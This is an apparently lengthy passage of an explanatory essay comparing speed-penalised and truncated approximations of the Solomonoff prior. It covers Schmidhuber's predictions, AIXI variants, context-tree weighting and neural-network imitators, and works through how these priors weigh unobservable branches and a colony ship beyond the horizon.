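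The Solomonoff prior gives A more weight than B if B has any extra code. The order reverses at $c=30$ under the Kt variant and at $c=15$ under the Speed Prior.

| Extra code in B | Solomonoff prior | Kt variant | Speed Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | A by $2^{10}$ | B by $2^{20}$ | B by $2^{10}$ |
| 20 bits | A by $2^{20}$ | B by $2^{10}$ | A by $2^{10}$ |
| 40 bits | A by $2^{40}$ | A by $2^{10}$ | A by $2^{50}$ |

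The Speed Prior favors speed less than the Kt variant does. A program that is one bit longer must run four times as fast to keep the same weight, compared with twice as fast under the Kt variant. To offset the 40-bit rule that deleted a spaceship at the cosmological horizon, leaving out everything beyond the horizon would have to cut the running time by a factor of $2^{80}$, or $2^{40}$ under the Kt variant.

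Under a speed prior, the odds between two observationally equivalent programs can change as the record gets longer, whereas they stayed fixed in every earlier case. Each weight includes the running time $t(p,x)$, which grows with the record and may grow faster for one program than for the other. Suppose the number of branches in A doubles at every measurement while B's time per branch stays the same. Even if B needs 40 more bits of code, it overtakes A after 40 measurements under the Kt variant and after 80 under the Speed Prior. This shift depends only on the number of measurements, not their results, so it isn't evidence about hidden branches in the usual sense.

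### Work that can wait

The comparison between A and B assumes that A computes all its branches before it prints what we see. A program does not have to work in that order. Program C, for example, spends every second step on our branch and the remaining steps on all the others. It prints our observations after about $2^{41}$ steps, only twice as many as B, and eventually reaches every branch if it runs forever. If C is as long as B, it has half of B's weight under either speed prior.

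C resembles B except that it sets the other branches aside instead of deleting them. If it needs $d$ bits more code than A, its weight relative to B is $2^{c-d-1}$ under the Kt variant and $2^{2(c-d)-1}$ under the Speed Prior. With $c=30$ and $d=20$, C outweighs B by a factor of $2^9$ or $2^{19}$, respectively. So a speed prior penalizes a program only for computing unobservable branches too early, not for containing them. Someone who reads the weights as beliefs about the world might conclude that the other branches exist but happen later than ours. The strangeness of that conclusion is a good reason to doubt that the order of a calculation describes anything outside the calculation.

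The assumption that B needs only $2^{40}$ steps is also doubtful for quantum mechanics. Branches interfere until decoherence separates them, and a program that follows one branch still has to compute the interference correctly. Suppose this shared work takes $2^{75}$ steps. A then takes $2^{75}+2^{70}$ steps and B takes $2^{75}+2^{40}$, so B is only about 3 percent faster. This difference amounts to 0.04 bits, so if B's code is even one bit longer than A's, A gets more weight under all three priors.

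In a world without quantum interference, computing only what affects an observer's observations can save time. In the earlier example of a row of cells, where each cell directly affects only its neighbours, updating a million cells 100 times takes $10^8$ calculations, but only 10,201 cell states can affect what an observer in one cell sees at the end. A program that computes just those states is about $10^4$ times as fast, enough to offset 13 bits of extra code under the Kt variant and 6 under the Speed Prior. To be this fast, the program has to store each state it computes. A plain recursive program, which recomputes earlier states whenever it needs them, would take nearly $10^{48}$ calculations.

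### Predictions about our universe

Schmidhuber applies the prior to the whole history of the universe. He adopts computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's thesis that a deterministic computation produces everything, and adds that the Speed Prior, or a similar prior for less efficient computers, gives the probability of each history. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) lists four predictions that follow.

The first is that our universe will not get many times older than it is now. The probability that it will reach $2^n$ times its present age is at most $2^{-n}$. A program that prints at a steady rate needs twice as many steps to print a history twice as long, so its weight halves. The lost half is not reassigned to other programs, and Schmidhuber treats it as the probability that the history ends. An age of about 14 trillion years, 1,024 times the present one, would then have a probability of at most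 one in 1,024. If later moments take longer to compute than earlier ones, the probability is lower still. It could be higher if the early universe was unusually hard to compute and we are still in that stage.

Nobody can test this prediction in practice. The time since Schmidhuber published it is only about two billionths of the age of the universe, and *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* itself says the prediction isn't verifiable. The probabilities of the next bit can also add up to less than one, and the prediction depends on treating the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends. If we instead rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, as Müller does with the Solomonoff prior, the prediction no longer follows.

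Schmidhuber also predicts that nothing in physics is truly random. Whatever looks random, such as the moment a neutron decays, should come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks like chance. The digits of π show that this is possible in principle, since they look patternless but a short program can print them. He expects the hidden pattern to connect events far apart, so experiments on entangled particles, which rule out many explanations that rely on purely local causes, don't refute his prediction.

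How strongly the prior supports this prediction depends on whether length counts once or twice. In GUESS, every random bit halves the time limit, so a world that keeps using chance soon runs out of time. The observer in the earlier example has seen a million fair-looking coin flips. If a program needs 30 extra bits to switch to printing heads forever, the Speed Prior gives that switch a relative weight of $2^{-60}$ when forecasting the next 1,000 flips. Each random-looking continuation gets $2^{-2000}$, so all $2^{1000}$ of them together get $2^{-1000}$, and all heads is $2^{940}$ times as probable as the rest combined. Under the Kt variant, which counts length once, the random-looking continuations together remain about a billion times as probable as all heads, as they are under the Solomonoff prior. Someone who counts length once therefore has no special reason to expect a hidden generator,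 unless they assume from the start, as Schmidhuber does, that a finite program determines the whole history.

No such generator is known. In 2003 Schmidhuber attributed the lack of evidence mainly to how few people had looked. Even if he is right, the search could fail because the observations are too incomplete to reveal the pattern, as if only 7, 19, 54 and 57 had been recorded from the numbers 1 to 100. He accepts that the prediction can be verified but that no experiment with a fixed deadline is certain to refute it.

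His prediction about quantum computers is easier to test. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, and describing $n$ entangled qubits on an ordinary machine takes up to $2^n$ amplitudes. Suppose simulating the rest of the world takes $2^{200}$ steps, and a working computer with 300 qubits raises the total to $2^{300}$. Adding a rule that made the computer malfunction would then increase a hypothesis's prior weight if the rule took fewer than 100 bits under the Kt variant, or fewer than 50 under the Speed Prior. Schmidhuber therefore expected large-scale quantum computation not to work well. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he said that machines for simulating quantum systems might work well, and limited the prediction to universal quantum computers of the kind that could break cryptographic codes.

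The evidence has moved somewhat against him. In 2024 researchers at Google reported a processor on which errors became rarer as they used more qubits to protect the same piece of data, which is what a large quantum computer would need. But the processor had only about a hundred qubits, far too few to break a modern code. Even a large working machine would refute the prior only if we also assume that the world runs on an ordinary computer, because the Speed Prior counts steps on an ordinary Turing machine. A quantum machine could compute the same history quickly, but nobody knows how an ordinary machine could simulate a quantum one without an exponential slowdown.

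The remaining prediction is that algorithms that need truly random input from their surroundings will not scale well. This is hard to test because programs that need random numbers usually use pseudorandom ones.

### Is computation scarce?

Schmidhuber's main argument for making a world's probability depend on its running time is about whoever might be computing that world. In his 1997 paper he had imagined a Great Programmer with no need to worry about time. By 2000 he supposed that even a programmer with enormous resources would be subject to the limits of computation and would choose FAST as the most efficient way to run all universes. We might be an accidental by-product of a search for something else. An observer inside one of these universes can't tell which phase is running, but should consider later phases less likely because they take more computation.

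He also thinks the Solomonoff prior has an odd implication. FAST would have to run through its phases forever to obtain $M(x)$, because no computable number of phases is enough for every $x$. So using that prior is like choosing a phase at random while giving zero probability to every phase that anyone could compute.

As an everyday comparison, the lecture notes that most of the data on your computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few files took hours, and very few took days. This is a fair description of computers whose owners pay for them and wait for results. It is weak evidence about a universe unless someone is also waiting for the universe's results, and it doesn't favor $1/t$ over other penalties that increase with running time.

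Yudkowsky takes the opposite view. In *Decoherence is Simple*, he describes a related theory called Minimum Message Length, in which one sends a friend a recipe for reproducing the data, and the mental effort of following it doesn't matter. His argument about memory in the spaceship case applies equally to time, since taking more steps doesn't exclude any alternative either.

This reply doesn't cover the case in GUESS, where coin tosses set a time limit. Limits of 1,024 and 2,048 steps do exclude each other, so in that case running times have to share probability. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the Solomonoff machine, which has no time limit, gives no reason to penalize running time, but it doesn't show that our world has no limit. Schmidhuber has described a world with a limit and given reasons why a programmer might want it, but he has no independent evidence that we live there.

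An idealised reasoner has a reason to prefer the Solomonoff prior even without knowing whether Schmidhuber is right. A computer can approximate the Speed Prior from below, so the universal mixture contains it as one hypothesis. If that hypothesis takes 500 bits to describe and Schmidhuber is right, someone who uses the Solomonoff prior loses at most about 500 bits of total predictive accuracy, up to a constant. Someone who uses the Speed Prior when he is wrong has no such guarantee, as the coin tosses show. In the LessWrong discussion *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance*, a reader who had seen the claim that the Speed Prior gives less optimal predictions asked whether that meant somebody already knew the true prior. It needn't mean that, because one prior can be the safer choice while the true one is unknown.

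The fact that the universe kept turning out larger than people thought is only a weak argument against the Kt variant. A world that takes a billion times as long to compute gets a penalty only 30 bits larger, which ordinary astronomical evidence easily outweighs.

Schmidhuber doesn't object to unobservable worlds. *The New AI* says that most of Everett's branches will remain unobservable forever but that assuming they exist makes the theory simpler, and it compares this to believing that apples fall on planets in other galaxies. The Speed Prior is compatible with this view because FAST runs every program. The other branches can exist as the output of other programs, and the program that prints our observations doesn't need to compute them.

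### A logarithmic charge for memory

The outline of *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* mentions penalizing both time and memory, but the formula for the Speed Prior counts only steps. Dividing each program's weight by the memory it uses, as in the spaceship case, penalizes memory in the same way as the Kt variant penalizes time. Each doubling of memory lowers the weight as much as one extra bit of program length. A machine can fill only a limited number of new cells per step, so apart from a constant, the memory penalty is never larger than the time penalty, and it is often much smaller.

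Suppose each branch needs $2^{20}$ bits of memory. If program A holds all $2^{30}$ branches at once, it needs $2^{50}$ bits, and program B gets more weight if it has fewer than 30 bits of extra code, as under the Kt variant. But if the branches no longer interfere, A can compute them one after another in the same memory, with a 30-bit counter. It then uses about 0.003 percent more memory than B, a penalty of 0.00004 bits, so A gets more weight if B has even one bit of extra code.

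A program can also account for interference without holding everything in memory at once, by adding the contributions of the possible paths to an amplitude one at a time, as in Feynman's formulation. This takes little memory but an enormous number of steps. A prior that penalizes memory can therefore leave the weight of many worlds almost unchanged, while one that penalizes running time might reduce it greatly.

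## Approximations that restrict the programs considered

The Speed Prior reduces a program's weight gradually as its running time grows, but never to zero. The most direct computable approximation of the Solomonoff prior instead runs every program of at most $L$ bits for at most $t$ steps and gives no weight to any that hasn't printed the observations by then. Other approximations replace general programs with a narrower family of predictors, or use a neural network trained to imitate the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

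### Running every program up to a limit

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define the truncated prior as

$$M_{t,L}(x)=\sum_{|p|\le L,\;U^t(p)=x*}2^{-|p|}$$

where $U^t(p)$ is what the machine has printed after $t$ steps. (They also limit the length of the output.) A program that meets both limits keeps its full weight, and every other program gets zero. As the limits grow, the sum rises towards $M(x)$.

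Programs A, B and C, from the comparison of many branches with one, need $2^{70}$, $2^{40}$ and $2^{41}$ steps to print our observations. Suppose they are 500, 520 and 510 bits long, and $L$ is large enough to allow all three.

| Time limit | Programs with any weight | Heaviest program | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2^{40}$ | None | – | – |
| $2^{40}$ | B | B | Our branch only |
| From $2^{41}$ to just below $2^{70}$ | B, C | C, by $2^{10}$ | Our branch first, the others later |
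| $2^{70}$ or more | A, B, C | A, by $2^{10}$ over C | All branches before printing |

Someone who read these weights as beliefs would at first be certain that the other branches don't exist. With twice the computing time and no new observations, the same person would be almost certain that they do. If $L$ were 505 bits, B and C would never appear, and A would take all the weight of the class at $2^{70}$ steps.

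Unlike the exact Solomonoff prior, the cutoff also lets hidden content affect predictions. Suppose a fast program of 515 bits fits the same record but predicts a different next observation. Without a time limit, the class of A, B and C outweighs this program by a factor of about $2^{15}$. With a limit of $2^{40}$ steps, only B remains from the class, and the 515-bit program outweighs it by 32 to one. With a limit of $2^{41}$ steps, C is also included, and the class outweighs the 515-bit program again.

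Fixed limits on program length and running time can't work for long. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits, so with $L=20$ fewer than one in 500 of the possible 30-bit records gets any weight. A longer record also takes more steps to print, so a program can exceed the time limit and drop out even if it has never predicted wrongly. The limits therefore have to grow with the data. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop and use the current estimate, the result is a computable predictor, which must fail on some computable sequence. Without such a rule, the estimates aren't really available to anyone.

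He also argues that this kind of approximation is too easy to achieve. For any computable prediction method, one can build a universal machine that, within suitable limits, imitates only that method. Every such method then counts as a truncated version of Solomonoff's. One could also build a machine on which A, or B, is the only program of its class inside the limits, so the table above depends on the machine as well as on $t$.

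### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl, a computable version of his ideal agent AIXI, also has limits on length and time, but they apply to policies rather than to hypotheses about the world. A policy here is a program that reads the history so far and outputs an action and an estimate of how much reward it will collect.

AIXItl first searches all proofs up to some length for policies that provably never overestimate their own value. Before each action, it runs every approved policy of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ computation steps, then takes the action proposed by the policy with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of $2^l t$ computation steps per action, plus the initial proof search.

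The value in those proofs is the expected reward under the full universal mixture. Nobody ever computes this mixture, but A and B keep their ordinary weights in it however long they take to run. A good policy doesn't have to simulate the world it acts in. For example, "take an umbrella when the barometer falls" is a short, fast policy that works even if the program for the weather needs $2^{70}$ steps.

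In AIXItl, a time limit that would remove A from a truncated prior leaves A in place and removes only the policies that would have to run A to choose their actions. As long as rewards depend only on observations, A and B give every policy the same value, so AIXItl never has to divide the weight between them.

### Averaging over prediction trees

Context-tree weighting uses trees as its hypotheses instead of general programs. Each tree assigns a probability to the next bit based on the last few bits. A tree with one leaf always uses the same probability. A tree with two leaves uses one probability after a 0 and another after a 1.

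In their appendix, Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the prior as a procedure for generating a tree. It starts with a single leaf, and a fair coin toss decides whether to keep the leaf or split it in two. The same is done for each new leaf, up to a maximum depth. With a maximum depth of 2, there are five possible trees.

| Tree | Coin tosses | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf, ignores the past | keep | 1/2 |
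| Two leaves, uses the last bit | split, keep, keep | 1/8 |
| Three leaves, uses a second bit only after a 0 | split, split, keep | 1/8 |
| Three leaves, uses a second bit only after a 1 | split, keep, split | 1/8 |
| Four leaves, always uses two bits | split, split, split | 1/8 |

If both leaves of the second tree assign probability 0.3 to a 1, the tree describes the same source as a one-leaf tree with probability 0.3, even though it splits on the last bit.

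If each leaf could have only three probabilities, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, each with chance 1/3, several trees would describe a fair coin. The one-leaf tree with 1/2 weighs $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$, and the two-leaf tree with 1/2 at both leaves weighs $\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac1{72}$. Larger trees with 1/2 at every leaf also describe it. The one-leaf tree weighs twelve times as much as the two-leaf tree, and no data can change that ratio. It has 87 percent of the total weight of the trees that describe a fair coin.

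The actual method draws each leaf's probability from a continuous distribution, which removes the redundancy because two leaves match exactly with probability zero. The one-leaf tree then has all the weight of the hypothesis that the source ignores the past. The four-to-one odds between the first two trees remain, but these trees leave their leaf probabilities open and so make different predictions. Suppose that in eight observations, each value of the last bit was followed by two 0s and two 1s. Averaged over all leaf probabilities, the one-leaf tree gives this record a probability of 0.00107 and the two-leaf tree 0.00055, so the odds in favor of the one-leaf tree rise from 4 to about 7.8.

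The average over trees is exact, which is remarkable given how many there are. Five trees at depth 2 become 458,330 at depth 5. But the recipe makes the same choice at every leaf, so the average has a recursive form. For a context $s$ above the maximum depth,

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{leaf}}(a_s,b_s)+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}$$

where $a_s$ and $b_s$ count the 0s and 1s that have followed $s$, and $P_{\text{leaf}}$ is the probability of those bits if $s$ is a leaf. Each new bit changes the counts for only one context at each depth. Joel Veness and colleagues combined this predictor with planning by random sampling, called Monte Carlo search, to build MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that can run on an ordinary computer.

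A tree consists only of contexts and probabilities, so none of these hypotheses contains a hidden world where a spaceship could exist beyond the horizon. This differs from getting a weight of zero under a truncated prior, because no pair of trees corresponds to Keep and Delete, and someone who predicts this way has no number to read as a belief about the ship. The restriction to trees also means that the method can learn only sources with a short memory. It predicts the binary digits of π as if they were flips of a fair coin, even though a short program prints them.

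### Many settings of one network

A neural network has a fixed number of adjustable parameters, or weights, and many settings of them compute the same function. A layer of 128 interchangeable units can be reordered in 128! ways (about $2^{716}$) without changing any output. This doesn't by itself favour simple functions, because nearly every function the network can compute has just as many reorderings.

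Unused units give simpler functions a larger share of the parameter space. If a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and each weight that matters must be right to within one percent of its range, a random setting meets the requirements of a function that needs the unit with probability $100^{-11}$. A function that doesn't need the unit only requires the outgoing weight to be near zero, which has probability 1/100, and the other ten weights can take any value. The simpler function therefore gets about $2^{66}$ times as much of the parameter space from this one unit.

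Singular learning theory, founded by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, makes this precise. The fraction of the space taken up by settings whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, is half the number of parameters in an ordinary statistical model and can be much smaller in a network with many redundant settings. Watanabe proved, under technical conditions, that $\lambda$ also governs Bayesian learning. If two kinds of solution fit $n$ observations equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, the one with the smaller coefficient gets about $n$ times the weight, apart from logarithmic factors.

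The ten free weights are like dead code that can contain anything. In the discussion of *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Lucius Bushnaq concluded that a uniform prior over a parameter space of fixed size is consistent with the account of induction in algorithmic information theory. This is a reasonable suggestion, but the counting argument holds for programs and Watanabe's theorem holds for Bayesian learning, and neither shows that a function's learning coefficient matches the length of its shortest program. A fixed network can't run arbitrary programs, and networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss rather than applying Bayes' rule.

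Sterkenburg discusses some experimental support from Mingard and colleagues, who drew random parameters for a network and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. The probability of a function roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ estimates the function's complexity from how much a standard compression algorithm shortens its description. The way the parameters were drawn made little difference. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that it has much to do with Solomonoff induction. Any predictor favours whatever some compressor makes short, so in his view the useful question is which data this particular preference suits.

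A network can also have hidden content. A unit that computes something elaborate but has an outgoing weight of exactly zero resembles program B on the five-program machine, which computed the digits of π but never printed them. As long as the outgoing weight stays at zero, gradient descent leaves the incoming weights where they started, because changing them wouldn't change the loss. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would erase the hidden computation. Whether it survives therefore depends on the training procedure and does not depend on the data.

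### Training networks to imitate the average

One can also train a network directly on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with BrainPhoque, their simple programming language of seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained the networks to predict each next symbol over 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. A network that did this perfectly would reproduce a truncated prior, normalized so that the probabilities add up to one.

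The researchers trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Larger ones generally predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from shortened versions of the programs that had generated the data. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. On separate data from random context trees up to 24 levels deep, the largest Transformers (the design behind most language models) and LSTMs (which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a memory) did as well as context-tree weighting, the best possible predictor for such data. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The researchers don't claim to have shown that any network is universal.

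Such a network can't learn how the weight of a class is divided among its programs, because the training data contain only the programs' output. The 1,000-step limit does affect what the network learns, since a world that computes all its branches before printing anything contributes no data.

Real networks only come close to the best predictor, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what this costs. Suppose the trained predictor's average loss is at most $\eta$ bits worse than that of the ideal mixture. Averaged over all sources according to their prior weights, its total squared error exceeds the ideal one by at most $\eta\ln2$. For one particular source of weight $w$, the excess can be of the order of $\eta/w$, and they prove that this bound is tight. (They report that AI tools developed and drafted the proofs, which they then checked and revised.)

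Their construction shows that a predictor can have a small average loss and still fail badly on a particular source. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the ideal mixture gives its opening string a probability of $2^{-20}$. Suppose also that the predictor is changed to give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 bits along that sequence. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss and occurs with probability at most $2^{-20}$ under the mixture, so the average loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. On this source, however, the predictor makes all 10,485 bad predictions, with a total squared error of about 5,200. The ideal mixture's total is at most 14 for a source of prior weight $2^{-20}$.

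A low average loss therefore gives little information about hypotheses whose weight is far below $\eta$. The guarantee is even weaker when a predictor is trained on one universal machine and tested on another. If a translator between the machines takes $c$ bits, the guarantee contains the term $4^c\eta$, which is about a million times $\eta$ for a ten-bit translator. Young describes the ideal for this kind of training, which uses a hyperprior over machines, but it is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's predictor.

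### Language models

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, treat a language model, together with the pseudorandom generator that picks its words, as one particular deterministic Turing machine. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. If Sterkenburg is right that every computable method approximates Solomonoff's on some machine, we learn very little about a model just from calling it an approximation. We would also need to know which hypotheses it favours and by how much.

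Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, use a language model only to propose hypotheses. Their tasks are small visual puzzles from the Mini-ARC collection, typically on grids of five by five cells, where one has to infer a rule from a few examples. GPT-4 writes six candidate rules in words for each puzzle. Each rule's score is its accuracy on the examples multiplied by

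$$1-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of its text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The scores then decide how much each rule contributes to the predicted colour of each cell. Compared with weights based on accuracy alone, this spread the probability more evenly over the candidates. Barber and colleagues accept that the method isn't universal, since no score can help if the model never proposes the right rule.

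The formula treats useless content very differently than $2^{-\ell}$ does. For example, three rules of 40, 60 and 80 tokens get simplicity scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. A fourth rule that repeats the first and adds 80 tokens about Odin is the longest, so it scores 0 and contributes nothing. But it stretches the scale, so the other scores become 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The 80-token rule, which had no influence before, now has half as much as the shortest rule if the two are equally accurate. Under $2^{-\ell}$, adding the rule about Odin would hardly have changed the other rules' weights.

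### Approximations that never agree

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two replies to critics of Solomonoff's theory are incompatible. When critics object that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, defenders usually reply that different machines agree in the long run. To the objection that the prior can't be computed, they reply that it can be approximated.

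The priors of any two universal machines dominate each other, so each gives positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the other. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that two people who start from these priors and see the same data will almost surely come to agree about all future observations. Computable approximations lack this property because, by Putnam's argument, each must give probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can exclude different sequences.

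Two simple predictors show what happens then. One assigns probability 1/2 to "zeros forever" and 1/2 to a fair coin, while the other assigns probability 1 to the fair coin. After ten zeros, the first gives "zeros forever" a probability of 0.999 and the second still gives it 0. Each further zero widens the gap. Neth cites a general result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one predictor gives some probability to something the other excludes, it must also give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

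One could accept only approximations that exclude exactly the same sequences. These would converge, but only because everyone had ruled out the same computable patterns in advance, and the theory was meant to avoid ruling any out. Neth also considers someone who says that the exact Solomonoff prior is their real belief and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it. He doubts that a person or a machine can hold an uncomputable prior, because whatever they do follows from something computable. This reply seems strong against anyone who wants to build a predictor, but weaker against someone who only wants a standard for judging predictors. The second person still faces Sterkenburg's objection that the standard doesn't determine which approximation to prefer.

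Neth's result threatens beliefs about the unobservable that rest on well-tested laws, such as Yudkowsky's belief in the ship. If two people's approximations never settle on the same laws, they have no shared basis for inferring what happens beyond the horizon. The result doesn't change the odds between Keep and Delete, or between physics with and without Odin, because convergence never applied to those odds.

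If both approximations give the true law some weight, they will come to agree on its predictions, but they can still treat the ship differently. Suppose two people use truncated priors and raise their time limits as the record grows. One raises the limit just fast enough for the recursive program, which computes only what can reach the observer. The other has a faster computer and allows enough time for Keep as well, which we can assume is the shorter program. Their forecasts will converge, but the second person's heaviest program will compute the ship and the first person's won't, and this difference is due only to the speed of their computers.

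## An agent that cares about what it cannot observe

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes a colony ship whose passengers can never report back. Two people whose computers differ in speed can disagree forever about whether the ship still exists. The disagreement doesn't matter as long as they only make forecasts, but it does if they have to pay for the ship. Whether an agent should send the ship depends on whether the agent's goals refer to its observations or to the world itself.

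### Why AIXI never has to answer

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, receives a reward as part of every observation. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes its probability for a history as the total weight of the programs that print the history's observations in response to its actions. The expected value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V(\pi)=\sum_q w(q)\,R(q,\pi),\qquad R(q,\pi)=\sum_t \gamma_t\,r_t(q,\pi)$$

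where $w(q)$ is the weight of program $q$, $r_t(q,\pi)$ is the reward that $q$ prints at time $t$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and the discounts $\gamma_t$ have a finite sum.

Suppose that Keep, which computes the ship beyond the horizon, and Delete, which erases it there, print the same observations whatever the agent does. The rewards are part of those observations, so both programs give every policy the same $R$, and together they contribute

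$$\big(w(\text{Keep})+w(\text{Delete})\big)\,R(\pi)$$

Only the class weight appears here, so moving all of Keep's weight to Delete would not change the value of any policy. AIXI won't launch if a launch uses up reward and brings none back, and it will launch if its operators reward it for launching, however the weight is split between Keep and Delete.

For an agent, programs are equivalent only if they predict the same observations for every possible sequence of actions. If pulling some lever would reveal the hidden region, Keep and Delete predict different observations after the pull, so they are in different classes even if the agent never pulls it.

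*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over the history of actions and observations. Such an agent could value launching ships for its own sake, because its launches are part of its history. But it would value them equally under Keep and Delete, so the weights within the class still cancel.

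### When a program stops printing

When some programs stop printing, the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to less than one. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance, because a program that stops printing makes no prediction about what happens next. Their agent considers every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations and values each policy at the lowest expected utility that any of these divisions gives.

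The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end is death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23$$

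If the end represents only ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, the smallest in this environment. This makes action 2 worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. No observation can settle which interpretation is right, since a dead agent observes nothing. The two interpretations give the same values if all rewards are non-negative and 0 is one of them, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward, as death does.

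Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to death, and they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Their utility function also assigns a single value to a history that ends, whatever the hidden world does afterwards. Such an agent therefore can't care directly about a colony that outlives it.

### Paying for the colony

Hibbard proposes a utility function that does depend on hidden states. He illustrates it with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from his mental model of them. If a program $q$ could have gone through various hidden histories $z$ while producing the observed history $h$, its utility is the average

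$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Hibbard uses only the single most probable program, but one can also average the result over all programs by weight.

Suppose the launch costs people on Earth 1 unit of utility and brings 1,000 units if the colonists go on existing beyond the horizon. Let $s$ be the within-class weight of the programs in which they do. Launching is better than staying by

$$1000\,s-1$$

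so the agent should launch if $s$ is greater than 1/1,000.

Under the Solomonoff prior, if Delete is 40 bits longer than Keep, $s$ is about $1-2^{-40}$, and the gain is about a billionth of a unit short of 999 units. But on another machine, which may give the same forecasts, Keep is ten bits longer than Delete, so $s$ is 1/1,025 and the agent should stay.

A penalty on running time favors Delete if erasing the distant region makes the program faster. The next table gives the expected benefit of launching, before subtracting 1 for the launch itself.

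| Delete is faster by | Solomonoff prior | Kt variant | Speed Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A factor of $2^{60}$ | 1,000 | 0.00095 | 1,000 |
| A factor of $2^{100}$ | 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.00095 |

The agent should stay if the factor is above about $2^{50}$ under the Kt variant, or $2^{90}$ under the Speed Prior, which counts length twice.

A third program, Defer, can reverse this result. It works on the distant region only every second step, as program C did with the other quantum branches, so it has half of Delete's weight if the two are equally long. The colonists exist in Defer, though later than in Keep, so $s$ is at least about 1/3 and the agent should launch. Defer could be 8 bits longer than Delete under the Kt variant, or 4 bits longer under the Speed Prior, without changing the decision. The colony's value then depends on the order in which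 a program does its work, which is hard to accept as a reason for or against sending anyone.

An agent that refuses to divide the weight within a class could count only the consequences on which all members of the class agree. Launching then loses 1 unit and gains nothing, so the agent stays, as AIXI does. It could instead allow any value of $s$ between 0 and 1 and judge each option by its worst case, which applies Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic rule to a problem they don't discuss. The worst case is $-1$ for launching and 0 for staying, so the agent stays even if the possible benefit is a billion units. A more permissive rule accepts any option that is best for some value of $s$, which allows both choices.

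Refusing to assign a probability therefore doesn't avoid the decision. An agent that stays acts like one that gives the colonists less than one chance in 1,000. The pessimistic rule has another problem. The class also contains programs in which a hidden population suffers if the ship stays at home, so both options have terrible worst cases, and the worse of the two determines the choice.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that it isn't unusual for an agent that learns only from observations to care about the colony, because nobody can interact with their own future self either. When you're hungry, you act now so that your future self will be well fed, so ordinary motives don't require a message back from the person who benefits. But AIXI can account for the meal because the later observations are part of its own history, while the colonists' observations never are.

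### Finding the colonists inside a program

The calculation assumed that the agent can tell which programs contain colonists, but a program is only a string of bits that changes the contents of a work tape. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2011) studied a simpler version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He asked what happens to an agent's goals when the agent replaces the model of the world that defined them. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects.

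His solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's. A function $\phi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ gives the utility of each old state, the utility of a new state is the expected value of $U$ under that distribution. To find $\phi$, a computer also searches for a translation in the opposite direction, and adjusts both until each model, after translation, predicts the other's changes of state and sensory outputs as accurately as possible.

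De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the old ends, and the middle position became an almost even mixture of the two old inner positions. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope.

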